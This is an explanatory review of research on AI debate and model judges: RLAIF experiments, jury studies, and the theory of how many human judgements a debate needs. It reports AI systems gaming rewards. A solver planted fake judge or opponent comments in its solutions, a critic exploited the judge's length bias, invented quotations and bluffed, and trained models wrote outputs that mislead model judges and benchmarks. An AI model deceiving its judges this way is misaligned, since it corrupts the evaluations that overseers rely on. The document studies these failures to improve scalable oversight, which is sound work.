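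*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* tracks this measure through a long training run. In RLAIF, or reinforcement learning from AI feedback, a model's verdicts supply the rewards. The Google DeepMind researchers trained a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class on competition-style mathematics. The judge was the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, whose weights never changed. In one version, the judge saw only the solution. In the debate version, the trained model also played a critic who argued against the solution.

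The judge voted eight times on each debate. If it accepted the solution in six of those votes, the solver earned 0.75 and the critic 0.25. Averaging eight votes reduces random variation, but a bias towards long answers will affect all eight because they come from the same model.

The researchers knew the right answers but used them only to measure progress, except in a comparison run where an answer checker supplied the rewards. These were the highest accuracies on problems held back from training:

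| Source of the reward | Peak accuracy |
|---|---|
| Judge, no critic | 72.6% |
| Judge, with critic | 74.7% |
| Answer checker | 77.3% |

The critic thus closed about 45% of the gap between the judge alone and the answer checker. The two-point difference is small and rests on three runs without a critic, four with one, and a single run with the checker. The critic's effect after the peak is more impressive. Accuracy stayed near its peak and the judge's MCC held up for much longer with a critic, whereas both fell without one even as the reward kept rising. A designer who doesn't have the right answers can't tell when to stop training, so avoiding the decline may be worth more than a slightly higher peak.

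Without a critic, the solver learned to write comments in its solutions that appeared to come from the judge or an opponent. About 90% of its solutions contained such comments by the time training was 30% complete. The judge's own explanations shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial. The comments disappeared when the solver faced a real critic.

But the critic also learned some bad behavior. It was instructed to confirm correct solutions, and early in training it often did. By the end it rarely conceded, because it earned a reward only when the judge rejected the solution. Many of its objections identified steps that the solver had skipped, but others were quibbles, such as whether the problem was about real or complex numbers.

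The experiment also depended on limiting the critic to 50, 100 or 150 words. In preliminary runs without a limit, the critic exploited the judge's preference for long texts by writing longer and longer objections, and it won almost every debate. The limit prevented this but left little space to explain a subtle error. The researchers think debate training with current models will probably lead to judge hacking unless the designer restricts the players.

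This helps reconcile their result with a less encouraging one. According to their paper, Wells and colleagues (2026) also trained a solver and a critic on mathematics with a weaker model as judge. The solver became more accurate, but judge hacking got worse during training as the critic learned to win with spurious objections. Wells and colleagues used easier problems, most of which their model could already solve, which is apparently why they limited how much it could reason. The DeepMind researchers see the easier problems as a key difference. The length limit may be just as important, since the DeepMind critic came to dominate the game without one.

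The solver can improve while the verdicts get worse, as long as the judge still accepts right solutions more often than wrong ones. Suppose the critic's attacks make the judge reject 60% of right solutions and 95% of wrong ones. A right solution then gets an average reward of 0.40 and a wrong one 0.05, so training still favors right answers. Such a judge might be tolerable if users see only the solver's answer and not the verdict. It would be useless for deciding whether a particular answer is safe to act on, because it rejects most of the right ones.

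The DeepMind researchers then weakened their judge by removing its hidden reasoning and limiting its reply to fewer than 50 words. Its verdicts deteriorated faster, and the critic began to invent quotations and accuse the solver of misreading the problem. Allowing the solver a rebuttal restored most of the lost accuracy. Elasky and colleagues had found almost no benefit from rebuttals, but their debaters were untrained and hadn't learned to bluff. Rebuttals probably help more when the critic has learned to bluff.

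Three variations did no better than the judge alone, or did worse. Allowing draws didn't help in preliminary runs, which counts somewhat against the draw rule that Kovarik suggested. Showing the judge two solutions side by side and rewarding the one it preferred led to faster hacking, because the judge's choice depended on things other than correctness. Nobody argued for either solution in that test, so it doesn't show that a debate between rival answers would fail in the same way. The third variation used a critic that didn't train along with the solver.

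Judge hacking also seems easy to learn. When the researchers used only a fifth of the problems, the solver learned more quickly to please the judge but was less accurate on new problems. They suggest this is because a trick that fools the judge works on nearly every problem, while a mathematical method works on only a few.

Reasoning before deciding doesn't fully protect a model judge from being misled. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) describes training without debate, in which a further "gold-standard" model made the final assessment. Models trained against judges that reasoned before deciding did well in that assessment, while those trained against simpler judges didn't. However, the successful models did well by learning to write outputs that mislead model judges, and these outputs also scored highly on Arena-Hard, a common benchmark that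 uses models as judges. A designer who checks one model judge with another could therefore miss the problem.

The judges in these training experiments were models, so the results don't show that people would have resisted being fooled for longer. Training on human ratings can also teach a model to give wrong answers convincingly, as Wen and colleagues found in a 2025 study that the DeepMind researchers cite. Mathematics is also a favourable subject, because a solver with the right number can defend it with a proof. On a question like how to share out a canal's water, either kind of judge may find it much harder to recognise a persuasive case for a bad plan.

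### Would a jury do better?

A majority vote can correct independent mistakes, but it lowers accuracy if the judges are wrong more often than right. If three independent judges are each right 40% of the time, the majority is right 35.2% of the time. A debater who finds an argument that fools most of the judges therefore does better against a panel than against a single judge.

In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Voudouris and colleagues (2026) argue that systematic mistakes by judges could let dishonest debaters win, and that a diverse jury might reduce this danger. They tested juries of people and juries of models. When they combined people's verdicts by majority vote, accuracy rose from 43.1% before the debate to 62.5% after it. Giving more weight to confident jurors produced 65.3%. These percentages are consistent with 45 and 47 correct verdicts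 from 72 groups, so the apparent advantage of weighting is a difference of two groups.

Discussion did not make the human jurors more accurate. After reading a debate, they were right 63.0% of the time before talking to each other and 62.2% afterwards. Putting one person in a discussion with two models also had little effect. The person's accuracy went from 54.3% to 57.1%, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

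Discussion could make panels of models less accurate. When panels of three copies of Claude Sonnet 4 had to reach a consensus, their accuracy fell from 49.0% to 44.0%. Jurors in the minority changed their answers 53.8% of the time, compared with 5.1% for jurors in the majority. In panels of seven jurors that used several different models and personas, discussion raised accuracy from 58.3% to 64.3%. The experimenters varied the models and personas together, so either could explain the gain.

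Voting didn't significantly improve the panels of models, but improvement was unlikely because the experimenters had assigned a false belief to most of the jurors in half of the panels. Those panels usually voted for the false statement, which shows what would happen if real jurors shared a bias. Copies of one model are likely to share biases, and even the nine different models in Gupta and Joshi's review made many of the same mistakes. Adding more models is therefore a poor substitute for adding a judge who makes different mistakes.

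People might well make different mistakes from a model. Rahman and colleagues' figures imply 32 disagreements in 100 debates, which is a rough indication of this. So a model could judge every debate, a person could judge some of them too, and a second person could review those on which they disagree. On those figures, the first person and the model would have agreed in about 68 debates and been right in 54 of those, or 79%, compared with 70% for either alone. But nobody would review the 14 debates that both got wrong.

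Confidence can also help select debates for review. In the later study, human judges were accurate in 61.3% of all verdicts and 75.0% of those with a stated confidence of at least 85 out of 100. Only 27.6% of verdicts met this threshold, so a designer who used it would have to send nearly three quarters of the debates to somebody else.

### How many human judgements does a debate need?

A person may not have to judge a whole debate. In Demski's adding example, the judge checks only one small sum. Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026) generalize this in *Debate is efficient with your time* by defining debate query complexity as the smallest number of bits (0s or 1s) that the judge has to inspect to decide a debate correctly.

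Their main theorem concerns PSPACE/poly, which is like PSPACE except that the computer may also use a fixed hint for each input length. They prove that these are exactly the problems a judge can decide by inspecting a number of bits that grows with the logarithm of the input length. If a problem's answer depends on every bit of the input, the number of bits the judge inspects must grow at least that fast.

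They also give a limit for particular problems. Suppose a circuit of *s* elementary logical operations would compute the answer. The judge then needs at most

log₂(*s*) + 3

bits. For a million operations, that is about 23 bits, and for a billion it is about 33. Doubling the size of the computation adds only one bit.

These results assume ideal debaters and a judge who never misreads anything. If the verdict depended on all 23 bits and a person got each one right 99% of the time, independently, the verdict would be right only about 79% of the time. Real questions also have to be in a form that a circuit can compute, and nobody knows how to write a circuit that determines whether the last farms on the canal are getting a fair share.

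*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026) comes closer to dividing the work between a person and a machine. The judge and the debaters are algorithms, and human judgement is represented by an oracle that answers any yes-or-no question. The aim is to solve as many kinds of problem as possible with as few queries to the oracle as possible. In such a protocol, the program could follow the argument, keep track of who challenged what and give the verdict. The person would answer only a few questions that the program can't settle.

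In this model, the debaters can consult the oracle too. Real debaters would usually have to predict what the person would say, and would sometimes be wrong. The program would also have to interpret the person's answers correctly. If the person says a share of water is fair and the program treats this as agreement that every farm gets enough, the verdict may be wrong even though the person answered correctly.

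Even a few judgements per debate can add up to a lot of work. If a training run contains a million debates and each requires 23 human answers at ten seconds apiece, people would have to spend about 64,000 hours answering. If they answered the questions for only a random sample of 1,000 debates and a model answered the rest, they would need about 64 hours. They could repeat the sampling during training to check whether the model's answers are moving away from theirs. However, the comparison may miss errors that people and the model share, because their answers would still agree.
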